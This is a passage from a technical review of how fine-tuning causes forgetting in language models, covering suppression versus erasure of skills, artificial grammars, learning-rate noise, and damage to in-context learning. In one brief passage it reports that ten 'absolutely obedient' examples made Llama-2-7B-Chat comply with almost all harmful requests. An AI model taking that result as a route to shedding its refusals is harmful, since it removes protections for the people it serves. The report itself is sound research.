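Equating a function vector with the task probabilities in the formula is an assumption. The formula requires a probability for every task, whereas a function vector is one average over many prompts. A fine-tuned model could also represent the same task with a different vector if its later layers had changed to match.

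They fine-tuned four chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B) on sequences of five tasks, with about 1,000 examples of each. Some sequences contained only classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. Others contained only generation tasks, such as writing summaries, and the rest mixed the two. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. After each task, they tested the models' general skills with no demonstrations and with five. The tests were HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a scene), CommonsenseQA, a set of general instructions called Alpaca, and an object-counting test.

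Scores sometimes recovered without any relevant training. As Llama-2-7B learned five summarisation tasks in a row, its object-counting score fell to 67% of the original after the second task, then rose to 122% after the fourth. Summarising doesn't teach a model to count, so the second task had probably suppressed the skill without erasing it.

To see whether the vectors changed too, Jiang and colleagues recalculated the function vector for each test after every task. They compared it with the original by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. On HellaSwag, during a sequence of generation tasks, the similarity explained 87% of the variation in zero-shot scores. That figure comes from a single sequence with few measurements, but a larger set of 40 measurements per test also showed a clear relationship on HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and Alpaca.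 Object counting, which the models had not forgotten, showed no relationship. The overall distance the weights had moved tracked forgetting much less closely than the similarity did.

Forgetting was worst on tests whose function vectors were least like that of the new task. This is compatible with the prediction that performance falls most on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data, because similar prompts can belong to different tasks. For example, "Where is my parcel?" is the same sentence whether the model should translate it or label it. Confusing two tasks does the most harm when their inputs look alike and their answers differ.

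### The same measurement, read as overwriting

Overwriting would also make the vector move as performance falls, because damage to the heads would change both. Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026) used the same measurement in *Grow, Don't Overwrite* and drew the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned Gemma3-1B and found that the similarity fell to 0.28 after training on a science entailment task and to 0.58 after training on translation. Only two or three of the ten most important heads stayed in the top ten. They interpret this as the representational drift that comes with catastrophic forgetting, which they attribute to new training overwriting old parameters.

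Jiang and colleagues found that the important heads in Llama-2-7B changed only slowly. The difference may come from the training, since Adila and colleagues updated every weight of a smaller model at ten times the learning rate. Function vectors have also failed to trigger tasks in the Gemma 3 family, so it is uncertain how well they represent the task there.

To prevent forgetting, Adila and colleagues duplicated parts of the network, froze the originals and trained only the copies. The similarity after entailment training was then 0.95, and the model kept almost all its accuracy on WinoGrande, a commonsense test. Yet only five of the ten most important heads were the same as before, so a network can change which heads matter most while keeping its skills. Another weakness in their evidence of lost knowledge is that accuracy on WinoGrande fell to nearly zero after ordinary fine-tuning on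 translation or entailment, when guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%. The model must often have given neither answer, as we would expect if its knowledge were suppressed.

### Adding and removing vectors

Interventions give stronger evidence than correlations. Jiang and colleagues took the function vector for HellaSwag from the original model and added it to the fine-tuned models while they answered HellaSwag questions. This raised the score by 7.3 points on average in one comparison. They also subtracted the vector for the task the model had just learned, and one model's score rose from 39.5 to 49.1.

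These results are good evidence of suppression. The same vector is used for every question, so it can't supply the answers. The models' weights must still have contained what they needed to answer the extra questions correctly.

They are weaker evidence that the models had misread the task. Adding a vector also raised the original Llama-2-7B's zero-shot scores on several tasks, so part of the gain on HellaSwag may be a general benefit unrelated to forgetting. As with reworded prompts, the original model is the control, and the vector should help the fine-tuned model more. Subtraction is more persuasive because it gives the model no information about HellaSwag. It removes only the direction associated with the new task, which should improve performance if the task-inference account is right.

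The size of both effects is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues tried each vector at five layers and reported the best result, so some improvement was likely by chance alone. They also used only 190 questions per test, which gives a score near 45% a standard error of about 3.6 points.

A vector could push the output towards the right answers without changing what task the network has inferred, so even a large effect would not prove that the vector had restored the model's own representation of the task. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared function vectors with the change that correct demonstrations naturally cause in a hidden state, using English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model and past-tense verbs in a Qwen model. The vectors that worked were 26 and 77 times as large as the typical natural change, and vectors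 of natural size did very little. Shih and colleagues multiplied their vectors by 10 and 15, whereas Jiang and colleagues added theirs at their original size in the forgetting experiments, so the mismatch may be smaller there.

Shih and colleagues also give an example of better evidence. They trained models to apply a series of moves to a hidden state and write down the result of each. When they changed the internal value of the current state without changing the text, a Qwen model applied the next move to the changed value in 80% to 91% of cases. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly. Nobody has shown this for the inferred task in a model that has forgotten. That would require editing the inferred task and checking that the model does the new task on any input.

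### Training that keeps the vectors in place

Jiang and colleagues also turned their diagnosis into a training method that adds two penalties to the usual fine-tuning error. One keeps the outputs of the important heads close to what they were before the current task. The other keeps the new model's predictions close to those of the previous model with the new task's function vector added. In effect, the model learns to do the new task with a function it already has.

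When Llama-2-7B was trained on classification tasks with ordinary LoRA, its average five-shot score on six general tests fell from 54.4 to 27.7. With the penalties, it fell only to 53.2. The zero-shot score fell from 49.9 to 45.8 with ordinary LoRA and to 49.8 with the penalties. The model also did slightly better on the new tasks when trained with the penalties.

The method prevents forgetting in this case, but it would do so under either explanation, because holding the heads steady also protects them from damage. A much cruder method, averaging the weights of the fine-tuned and original models without using function vectors, raised the five-shot score from 27.7 to 44.3, recovering more than half of the loss.

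### Why did demonstrations make things worse?

One result of the same study is awkward for task inference, which predicts that few-shot scores should fall less than zero-shot ones. Jiang and colleagues found the opposite. The table gives the change in the average score on the four general tests, in points, with the zero-shot change first and the five-shot change second:

| Model | After classification | After generation | After mixed tasks |
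|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −4.5 / −19.6 | −3.4 / −9.5 | −3.4 / −12.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | −5.2 / −8.6 | −10.7 / −16.3 | −10.2 / −12.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.8 / −5.9 | −5.2 / −12.7 | −1.2 / −8.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | +2.4 / −4.9 | −5.1 / −12.2 | +4.7 / −4.7 |

In all twelve cases, fine-tuning hurt five-shot performance more than zero-shot performance. Nine results from other task sequences show the same pattern. In seven of the 21 cases, the fine-tuned model did worse with five demonstrations than with none. After classification training, Llama-2-7B scored 47.4% on HellaSwag without demonstrations and 24.2% with five. Each question has four options, so with demonstrations the model did about as well as guessing.

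A lower prior alone can't cause this, because each demonstration should still raise the probability of the right task. Performance on few-shot prompts should also have dropped less because they look less like the fine-tuning data, which consisted of single questions.

Fine-tuning improved some zero-shot scores that had started very low, and these gains offset losses elsewhere in the average. Mistral's score for counting objects, for example, rose from 5% to 15% after classification training. But such gains can't fully explain why the five-shot loss is larger than the zero-shot loss, because it is still larger in all twelve cases when the average includes only HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA.

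Few-shot scores also started higher. Before fine-tuning, five demonstrations raised Mistral's average by 13 points and Llama-2-13B's by 12. If fine-tuning taught these models to ignore demonstrations, they would lose that advantage on top of any other loss. This may explain much of the gap for these two models, but it can't explain why demonstrations lowered Llama-2-7B's scores after fine-tuning, since its original advantage was only 4 points.

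Jiang and colleagues reply that fine-tuning distorts how the model infers a task from demonstrations, so that even a few-shot prompt activates the function vector for the new task. In the terms used here, fine-tuning has changed the prompt likelihoods as well as the prior. They point to Llama-2-7B's CommonsenseQA results during training on generation tasks. Five-shot scores fell faster than zero-shot scores while the function vector was shifting, and the five-shot scores recovered once it had settled.

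This reply is plausible, and it keeps the idea that the model infers the wrong task. But if it is right, more than the prior has changed, and clear demonstrations won't necessarily rescue a suppressed skill. The reply also risks explaining too much, since both success and failure with demonstrations would count as support. A stricter test would check whether the failing model's hidden state on a HellaSwag prompt with five demonstrations is closer to the function vector for classification than to the one for HellaSwag.

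Demonstrations may also do more than identify a task. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes task recognition to some attention heads and learning the task from the prompt to others. Fine-tuning could damage the heads that learn the task and leave the ones that recognise it intact. Lee and colleagues show that fine-tuning can harm few-shot performance in a simplified kind of transformer. If the same happens in large models, the extra five-shot loss is damage to in-context learning, and the model need not have misread the task.

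### A thin wrapper over an old skill

Experiments on much smaller networks had already suggested that fine-tuning leaves old skills largely intact. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, trained small transformers to count how often a given letter appears in a string. They then took networks that were good at counting a's and fine-tuned them to count b's. In some versions, every training string had exactly one more b than a, so a network could get every training answer right by counting the a's as before and adding one.

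That seems to be roughly what the networks learned. They did badly when asked to count a's, but deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of this ability. Deleting so few neurons could hardly teach a network to count. The researchers could still read the number of a's from the hidden states with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to those states. They use the term "wrapper" for the small change that fine-tuning adds on top of an old skill.

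The researchers tested the idea on language models that write children's stories. They pretrained the models on stories that included plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. One version then produced twists in 12% of stories, the same share as a comparison model that had seen no twists in pretraining. The researchers next trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the first model produced them in 56% of stories and the comparison model in 31%, so the first had kept something useful from pretraining.

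These results depend on a low learning rate during fine-tuning. At one hundredth of the pretraining rate, the network retained its old skills well. At one tenth, the probes sometimes read the old count less accurately, and the network could change which letters it attended to.

Wrappers and misread tasks both hide an intact skill, but at different points. On the task-inference account, the delivery company's model never starts translating. With a wrapper, it might still work out the French internally and then turn the result into a label. The networks in the counting experiments also failed even though their prompts began with markers that named the operation and the letter. A clearer prompt may not remove a wrapper, because the wrapper acts after the network has used the old skill.

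### Task alignment and underlying knowledge

Zheng and colleagues, who coined the term "spurious forgetting", write performance as "task alignment" plus "underlying knowledge", where task alignment is the model's ability to apply its knowledge to a particular task. The plus sign is best read loosely, because a model that knows everything but can't apply it should score near zero. The relationship is closer to a product, like that of the task posterior and competence.

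In their experiment with fictitious people, the researchers repeated the brief retraining on copies of the model from throughout its training on the new people. Recovered accuracy declined slowly and was still 96% at the end. This suggests that the training also did some damage to the facts, but far less than the ordinary scores imply.

They then compared the weight changes at different stages of training. Accuracy on the old questions collapsed during the first 150 steps. These steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier training on questions had, which suggests that they mainly undid that training. Later steps moved the weights in very different directions, especially in the bottom layers, which process the input first. The researchers therefore froze the bottom layers while the model learned about the new people. With seven layers frozen and training stopped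 early, accuracy on the old questions was 44%, compared with 11% after ordinary fine-tuning, and the model still answered more than 99% of the new questions correctly. This prevented less than half of the drop in accuracy on the old questions. Mixing in 20% of the old questions kept accuracy at 77%.

Freezing layers has mixed results elsewhere. On a series of edits to a model's factual knowledge, freezing one layer after the first batch raised the success rate from 62% to 71%, but freezing six layers throughout lowered it to 51%. Zheng and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that told it to be absolutely obedient, after which it complied with almost every harmful request. Freezing six layers during this training cut compliance to about 1%. Freezing may have protected the old behaviour, or the model may never have learned to be obedient.

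In another version of the experiment, they let the model become obedient and then trained it on ten refusals. It went back to refusing about 99% of harmful requests. Ten examples are too few to teach a model to recognize the full range of harmful requests from scratch, but a model that had learned to refuse everything would get the same score.

Task alignment is broader than task inference. It covers any failure to apply knowledge, and the failure in the biography experiment doesn't look like a misread task. Zheng and colleagues also found that task alignment depends on layers that task inference wouldn't suggest. The input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the network uses any context, were important. A token's embedding is the same in every prompt, so it can't reflect evidence from the rest of the prompt, which task inference requires. The ten heads that Jiang and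 colleagues used for Llama-2-7B are in the middle of the network, which is more consistent with task inference.

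## Does suppression turn into erasure as fine-tuning goes on?

At the end of the biography experiment, brief retraining could still recover nearly all the old facts, but much longer fine-tuning might have destroyed them. Testing this requires measuring a model's output separately from the knowledge it retains. Luo and colleagues did this with transformers trained on an artificial language whose rules the researchers knew completely.

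### A language with interchangeable parts

The language comes from the Random Hierarchy Model, which *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced to study how networks learn layered structure. Each symbol can expand into any of m pairs of lower-level symbols, called synonyms. No pair belongs to two symbols, so a reader can always work back from the text to the symbols behind it.

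Here is a tiny invented version with m = 2. Fine-tuning will keep one expansion of each symbol and delete the other:

| Symbol | Kept expansion | Deleted expansion |
|---|---|---|
| P | B C | D B |
| Q | C D | D C |
| B | x y | z z |
| C | y x | z y |
| D | y z | x x |

The full grammar can produce eight four-letter strings from P. If P becomes B C, B becomes x y and C becomes y x, the string is "xyyx". If B becomes z z instead, the string is "zzyx", which has the same structure. The fine-tuning data contains only kept expansions, so P always appears as "xyyx" and Q as "yxyz".

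In the main experiment, Luo and colleagues used 24 symbols at each level, four levels of rules and sequences of 16 tokens. Each symbol had six expansions, and fine-tuning kept three of them, which cut the number of possible sequences from about 11 trillion to 344 million. The networks had 12.6 million parameters. They saw 128 million sequences in pretraining, a tiny fraction of the 11 trillion, so they had to learn the rules to predict new sequences well.

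Fine-tuning then continued for up to 10 million steps, ten times as long as pretraining. The narrower data contained no new rules, and training did not explicitly penalize the model for using the deleted ones.

### Writing, representing and reading

The researchers measured three things throughout fine-tuning. For one of them, they generated 8,192 sequences from the networks at each checkpoint, worked out the structure of each sequence, and counted how often it used a deleted expansion. With three of six expansions deleted, the original networks used a deleted one half the time.

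Luo and colleagues also took a sequence made of kept expansions, replaced one with a deleted synonym, and compared the network's hidden states near the end of the two sequences. A similarity close to 1 means that the network treats the two expansions alike, as Cagnetta and colleagues had found that well-trained networks do. As a baseline, Luo and colleagues replaced the symbol being expanded with a different one. If the similarity falls to this baseline, the network treats a deleted synonym like an unrelated symbol.

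The remaining measurement tests whether the network can still recognise deleted expansions. The network has to predict the last token of a sequence in which all the symbols above that token use kept expansions and the rest use deleted ones. In the tiny grammar, it might be given "zzy" and have to predict the fourth letter. If it recognises "zz" as B, it can infer that C comes next, and a C that starts with y ends in x. If it no longer recognises "zz", the answer could just as well be z, because D also starts with y.

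This reading test separates suppression from erasure better than the other two. A network that never writes z z may have lost the rule or only stopped using it. Comparing hidden states is a more direct test of the knowledge, but two states can be similar even if the network doesn't use what they share. To do well on the reading test, the network must use its knowledge of z z, but it only has to write an x, which fine-tuning permits. The test can therefore detect that knowledge even when the network suppresses z z in its output. It doesn't show that the network could still write z z, which may depend on other weights.

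### Fast suppression, slow loss

The use of deleted expansions fell from one half to nearly zero at every level of the grammar, starting with the lowest level and ending with the top. With three expansions kept, each level took roughly √3 (1.7) times as many steps as the one below it. In pretraining, the number of steps needed to learn a level grew about sixfold from one level to the next. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning is faster because it reuses structure the network has already built.

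The hidden states hardly changed during this period. Their similarity stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps, and the networks predicted permitted continuations of deleted expansions almost as well as possible. Eventually the similarity fell, and performance on the reading test got worse at about the same time. Networks trained on grammars with eight or ten expansions per symbol went through the same two phases.

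The researchers also retrained one network on the full grammar, starting from different points in its fine-tuning. When retraining began after suppression but before the hidden states had changed, the network relearned the deleted rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them. When retraining began after the hidden states had changed, it kept this advantage only at the top level.

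But relearning had already started to slow while the hidden states were intact. Fine-tuning kept making the deleted expansions less probable, so retraining had more suppression to undo. Slower relearning is therefore weak evidence of erasure unless another test also shows a loss.

### Steady pushes and accumulated noise

The knowledge is eventually lost even if nothing in the new data contradicts it. Luo and colleagues propose that random changes to the weights gradually erase it. Each training step uses a small random batch of sequences, so its gradient differs from the average gradient. These differences keep changing the weights even after the network has learned the new data.

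They tested this by varying the learning rate, the step size η. With the Adam optimiser, each weight moves by roughly η per step, however large the gradient is. If every step pushes a weight in the same direction, it moves a distance of about η × t in t steps. If the directions are random, most of the movement cancels out and the distance is only about η × √t. The number of steps needed to move a distance d is therefore:

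steady push: t = d / η

random steps: t = (d / η)²

For an invented distance of 0.1, the learning rates in the experiment give:

| Learning rate | Steps with a steady push | Steps with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 333 | 111,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.00003 | 3,333 | 11 million |

The time to suppression was proportional to 1/η, as expected from a steady push, and the time to the loss of representations was proportional to 1/η², as expected from noise. Late in fine-tuning, the distance of the weights from their pretrained values also grew roughly with √t. These results are strong evidence for the noise explanation in this grammar, since a single steady process would have made both times scale with η in the same way.

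Another possible cause was that next-token training keeps lowering the probability of tokens that never appear, even when they are already very improbable, which might gradually damage the information the network stores about them. The researchers removed that pressure by ignoring any wrong token once it was less than about 1/3,000 as probable as the network's most probable token. The use of deleted expansions then levelled off at a small value, but the hidden states deteriorated on the same schedule as before.

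Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Its effect builds up over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η at 0.0001 and λ at 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. The networks lost the deleted rules sooner when this time was shorter than the time noise took to erase them. A weak pull towards the pretrained weights delayed this loss, and a strong enough one prevented it for the whole run. Neither weight decay nor the pull changed how quickly the networks stopped writing deleted expansions, so suppression must need only a small change in the weights.

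### A bilingual model that stops writing French

To test the idea on natural language, Luo and colleagues trained a small transformer with about 34 million parameters on English and French web documents. They machine-translated every sentence and chose the language of each one at random, so a document could switch languages from one sentence to the next. They then fine-tuned the model on English alone.

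French disappeared from the model's output well before 100 steps, but the other measurements changed more slowly. After about 100 steps, the model's hidden states for a French sentence became more like those for the same sentence with its words shuffled, a sign that they were encoding less of the sentence's meaning. The model also got worse at using a French passage to predict the English sentence that followed. A relevant French passage had previously helped as much as a relevant English one, but it hardly helped by the end of fine-tuning.

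The speed of relearning changed in the same way. When the researchers resumed bilingual training after 100 steps of English, the model returned almost immediately to its original level in French. After 1,000 steps or more, it relearned French much more slowly, at nearly the same rate as a model trained only on English. The results were similar when they fine-tuned on French instead, and when they replaced French with Turkish, which shares much less structure with English.

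Loss followed suppression much sooner here than in the artificial grammar. French was already hard to recover after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, 1% of the length of pretraining. The cause is also less certain, because the researchers varied the learning rate only in the grammar experiments. These results are not yet enough to predict how long a suppressed skill will last in another model.

### What a prompt can still do

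Luo and colleagues suggest that large models whose lost skills return under a different prompt are between the two phases. Task inference can describe this stage, since the output has changed but the underlying knowledge is largely intact. It doesn't describe the later stage, when the network can no longer access the deleted rules whichever task it infers. By then the prompt is also much weaker evidence of the task, because a network that can't recognise z z can't use it as a sign that the old grammar applies.

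Even in the early stage, however, prompting did not bring back the deleted rules. The researchers gave the fine-tuned networks the first half of a sequence from the full grammar and had them generate the second half. About 127 in 128 of these prompts would contain at least one deleted expansion, which is impossible under the narrowed grammar. A Bayesian reasoner choosing between the two grammars would therefore infer the full one and return to using deleted expansions half the time. But once suppression was complete, the networks used the kept expansions almost everywhere in the second half. The symbols they generated usually fitted the first half, so they could usually still parse it.

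This counts against a simple change in the prior over two grammars, but pretraining may explain why the prompts failed. Every expansion in the full grammar is an independent choice, so pretraining gave the networks no reason to learn that a deleted expansion early in a sequence makes later ones more likely. The language of each sentence in the bilingual documents was also random, and a French passage did not keep French continuations probable after fine-tuning on English. In ordinary text, French is usually followed by more French, so a model pretrained on ordinary text might respond better to a French prompt.

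Research on unlearning, which deliberately trains a model to lose chosen material, has also found skills that can be recovered by retraining but not by prompting. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, studied models whose performance had collapsed on both the material to be removed and the material to be kept. In some of these models, brief retraining restored performance but five demonstrations in the prompt did not.

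### Larger models and other training

The evidence from larger models is mixed. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on Python code that used only one style of indentation or one way of inserting values into text. They found a similar separation between output and representations, but only in limited cases.

Most fine-tuning teaches something new rather than just narrowing the old data. When the researchers replaced all the rules at one level of the grammar, the networks first fell back on the levels below, whose rules had not changed. They then relearned the changed level and those above it. The researchers measured how well the networks represented the new grammar, so the measurements don't show whether the old rules were gone. But the result shows that new rules can disrupt the use of existing structure early in fine-tuning, without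 a long period in which only the output changes.

If the noise explanation is right, a lower learning rate should do less damage for the same amount of learning. If learning depends on the learning rate η times the number of steps t, keeping that product fixed makes the random movement of the weights proportional to √η. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with a billion parameters each on assistant conversations at several learning rates and compared them at the same training loss. The differences were in the predicted direction. Models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their hidden states had moved further from those of the original models.

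But much of that movement happened in the earliest steps, when little noise could have accumulated. Within a single step, doubling the step size roughly doubled how far the hidden states moved but less than doubled the improvement in the loss. Rofin and colleagues relate this to sharpness, a measure of how strongly the loss curves around the current weights. Versions from later in pretraining were sharper, and both their hidden states and their test scores changed more under fine-tuning. So fine-tuning changed these models' representations as well as their output. This doesn't prove that knowledge was lost, because a network can represent the same information in a different direction.

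Luo and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning may behave differently. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with each method on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. Across methods, forgetting increased as the model's output probabilities on the new task moved further from the original ones. The size of the weight change did not consistently predict forgetting.

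That seems to conflict with the grammar experiments, in which representations were lost as the weights moved away from their starting point. The difference may come from what each group measured. Shenfeld and colleagues used ordinary test scores, which drop whether an ability is suppressed or erased. Suppression needs only a small change in the weights. Scores also don't always keep falling as training continues. Palit and colleagues found that recall of old facts can collapse and then partly return during further training on new facts alone.

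### When the weights are full

Accumulated noise can take a long time to erase a skill that the new data doesn't contradict. But a model with little room for new knowledge may have to overwrite old knowledge much sooner. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 6 million parameters could hold at most about 3 megabytes.

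They pretrained models of this size and then fine-tuned them on Spanish, with a penalty for changing the models' predictions on text the models had generated before fine-tuning. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 could improve only by getting worse at English. In further experiments, a weak penalty let every model reach a set target in Spanish, but with severe forgetting. Under a strong penalty, small or heavily pretrained models failed to reach the target within 100 passes through the data.

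Task inference does not easily explain this trade-off. Assigning a higher probability to Spanish should take up very little capacity, and the penalty should have discouraged the model from doing so in English text. The heavily pretrained models more likely had to lose some of their English ability to make room for Spanish. The size of that loss is uncertain because Marek and colleagues measured forgetting by how well the models predicted English text, and suppression can worsen those predictions too.

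With enough spare capacity, the penalty on self-generated text prevented nearly all forgetting. It also worked when the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and tested it on science and general knowledge. They conclude that forgetting comes from changes in the model's predictions on the kind of text it saw in pretraining, and that learning something new doesn't make it unavoidable.

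Lowering the learning rate also reduced forgetting, but only down to a certain rate. Below that, training took more steps and ended with no less forgetting. If accumulated noise were the only cause, forgetting should have kept shrinking, so some of it probably came from the consistent effect of training on Spanish text, which could have either overwritten English or suppressed it.

Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, and only the Llama test used a model at the billion-parameter scale. Marek and colleagues inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining loss instead of measuring how much information the weights held. A lack of spare capacity could still matter for small models in practical use, since developers train some of them on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter.

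## Can fine-tuning damage in-context learning itself?

Demonstrations can bring back a suppressed skill only if the model can still use them. Fine-tuning might damage that ability too, which could help explain why some chat models lost more few-shot than zero-shot performance. Lee and colleagues worked out how this could happen in a network simple enough to solve exactly. After they trained it for zero-shot accuracy on one task, demonstrations made its predictions worse, even demonstrations of that task.

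### A network simple enough to solve

The tasks are linear regression problems like those Raventós and colleagues used. θ is the hidden list of d weights, and the answer to an input x is θ·x plus noise with variance σ². A prompt contains n demonstrations, each an input x_i with its answer y_i, followed by a query x whose answer slot holds a zero. In pretraining, θ changes from prompt to prompt, so the network has to infer θ from the demonstrations.

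In an attention head, the query and key matrices give each pair of positions in the prompt a score, and the value matrix determines what each position passes on. An ordinary transformer then applies the softmax function to the scores. Linear attention leaves this step out, which makes the mathematics much easier. Lee and colleagues used a single layer of linear attention and merged the query and key matrices into one. Leaving out entries that are zero in the solutions below, the network computes

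prediction = (sum over the n demonstrations and the query of value × score) / (n + 1)

value of entry i = v·x_i + u × y_i

score of entry i = q + x_iᵀMx

The value matrix supplies v and u, and the query-key matrix supplies q and M. The number x_iᵀMx measures how well the input x_i matches the query x, and M determines how the two are compared.

After pretraining on long prompts, v and q are zero, u is 1, and M is Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the matrix Σ that describes how the inputs vary. The network therefore averages the demonstrations' answers, weighting each by how well its input matches the query. As demonstrations accumulate, this average approaches θ·x, the correct answer without the noise. With no demonstrations, the network always predicts zero, the best guess when the weights in θ are equally likely to be positive or negative.

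### How demonstrations dilute the query

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned both matrices on prompts without demonstrations, all from one task, θ₀. For any positive number w, these settings give the lowest possible error:

v = wθ₀, u = 1, q = 1/w, M = 0

On a zero-shot prompt, the query's value is wθ₀·x and its score is 1/w, so the prediction is θ₀·x. The only remaining error is the noise, σ². The network has stored the task in its value matrix. But with M at zero it no longer compares the query with anything, and every entry gets the same score. With n demonstrations, the prediction becomes

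[θ₀·x + sum over demonstrations of (θ₀·x_i + y_i / w)] / (n + 1)

Only the first term depends on the query, and the network divides it by n + 1. The other terms come from inputs that have nothing to do with the query, and they average out to zero. After 20 demonstrations, the prediction contains 1/21 of the right answer plus some random variation. With more and more demonstrations, it tends to zero whatever the query is, and the error rises to

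σ² + θ₀ᵀΣθ₀

The second term is the variance of the noise-free answers, so this is the error of a network that always predicts zero. On θ₀ itself, the error for any number of demonstrations is

σ² + n / (n + 1)² × [(n + (1 + 1/w)²) × θ₀ᵀΣθ₀ + σ²/w²]

In their experiments, Lee and colleagues used d = 5, σ² = 0.1 and θ₀ᵀΣθ₀ = 1. With these values, the fully fine-tuned network has an error of 0.1 with no demonstrations, and the error approaches 1.1 as the number of demonstrations grows. The network they trained matched the formula with w = 0.52, which gives an error of 2.58 after one demonstration and 1.41 after 20. Even with the most favourable w, a single demonstration would raise the error above 0.6.

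On the opposite task, −θ₀, the fine-tuned network has a zero-shot error of 4.1, because it gives the θ₀ answer when the right one has the opposite sign. With many demonstrations, its error falls to 1.1 because its predictions shrink towards zero, which is closer to the right answers. A researcher looking for a suppressed skill could mistake this drop for a partial recovery, even though the network has learned nothing about −θ₀.

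### Tuning only the value matrix

If fine-tuning leaves the query-key matrix alone, M stays at Σ⁻¹ and the network can still compare demonstrations with the query. The best zero-shot setting is then v = θ₀/(d + 4). The query's score is now xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which varies from one query to the next, so the prediction is θ₀·x multiplied by a factor that is sometimes too large and sometimes too small. The zero-shot error is

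σ² + 2/(d + 4) × θ₀ᵀΣθ₀ ≈ 0.32

With many demonstrations and u = 1, the stored task adds only a small bias to the prediction. The error falls to σ² + θ₀ᵀΣθ₀/(d + 4)², or about 0.11, whichever task the demonstrations come from.

The formulas give these errors on θ₀, with u at 1 throughout and w at 0.52 for full fine-tuning:

| Demonstrations | Pretrained | Both matrices tuned | Value matrix tuned |
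|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.98 | 2.58 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 1.17 | 0.19 |
| Limit | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.11 |

Two figure captions in the paper disagree with its formulas. One gives the limit for full fine-tuning as 1 instead of 1.1, and the other gives the zero-shot error as 3.1 instead of 0.32.

Adding one demonstration to the prompt raises even the pretrained network's error, because a single noisy example is too little data to estimate five weights well. The sign of damage from fine-tuning is therefore error that stays high as the prompt gets longer, not a rise in error on short prompts. Tuning only the value matrix avoids this damage, although that network still needs a few dozen demonstrations to beat its zero-shot error.

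Zero-shot training leaves u undetermined, because u multiplies an answer slot that holds zero. Lee and colleagues considered choosing u to improve few-shot predictions on θ₀ by adding a few-shot loss, the error on prompts with demonstrations of θ₀. For long prompts, the best u for this loss is 8/9, which lowers the error on θ₀ from 0.112 to 0.100 but raises the error on −θ₀ from 0.112 to 0.149. The stored task biases every prediction towards θ₀, and the lower u corrects for this only when the demonstrations also come from θ₀. Among tasks whose answers vary equally, the increase in error is larger for tasks less like θ₀.

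### Why a stronger prior would not do this

A Bayesian reasoner who was certain of θ₀ would ignore the demonstrations and keep an error of 0.1. One who was nearly certain would become more certain after seeing examples of θ₀. A changed prior therefore can't explain why the fully fine-tuned network does so much worse on θ₀ after seeing many examples of it.

Small or temporary rises in error are compatible with Bayesian inference. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, studied the ideal Bayesian predictor for regression tasks that come in clusters. They found that its error can rise at first, because a few examples may point to the wrong cluster, and then fall with more examples. Noise in the examples can also move a Bayesian predictor away from a first guess that was exactly right.

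But these effects wear off. Suppose the reasoner's prior is a bell curve centred on θ₀, equally wide in every direction. In the example above, its error on θ₀ after 20 demonstrations would be below 0.14 however wide the curve was, because the reasoner would do at least as well as a least-squares fit to the demonstrations that ignored the prior. The fully fine-tuned network's error is ten times as large and never returns to 0.1.

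Changed prompt likelihoods don't explain the result either. If fine-tuning had made the network treat demonstrations as uninformative, it would keep predicting θ₀·x, which is wrong for other tasks but right for θ₀. Instead, demonstrations make its predictions worse even on θ₀, which it gets right without them. Fine-tuning has therefore damaged the network's competence on few-shot prompts. This differs from losing one old skill because the network can no longer learn any task from its prompt.

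### How far the result carries

The network's simplicity accounts for part of the damage. It has only one layer, so it can store θ₀ only in attention. That layer can't be exactly right on every zero-shot prompt and also learn arbitrary tasks from demonstrations. The first requires the query's score to be the same for every query, but the second requires M to be proportional to Σ⁻¹, which makes that score vary. A real transformer has many layers, and other components between the attention steps could store a new task without changing the comparisons that attention makes. Lee and colleagues found similar behaviour with two attention heads, but they leave softmax attention and deeper networks to future work.

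Even this network could avoid the harm to θ₀ itself, because many other settings also minimise the zero-shot error. For example, the query-key matrix has an unused entry that could add a multiple of y_i × (θ₀·x) to each demonstration's score. This would change nothing on a zero-shot prompt, where the only answer slot holds zero. With the right multiple, the prediction would also approach θ₀·x as demonstrations of θ₀ accumulate. The network would still be unable to learn other tasks, but its error on θ₀ would return to 0.1. Training doesn't find this solution because the entry starts at zero and zero-shot prompts provide no gradient for it.

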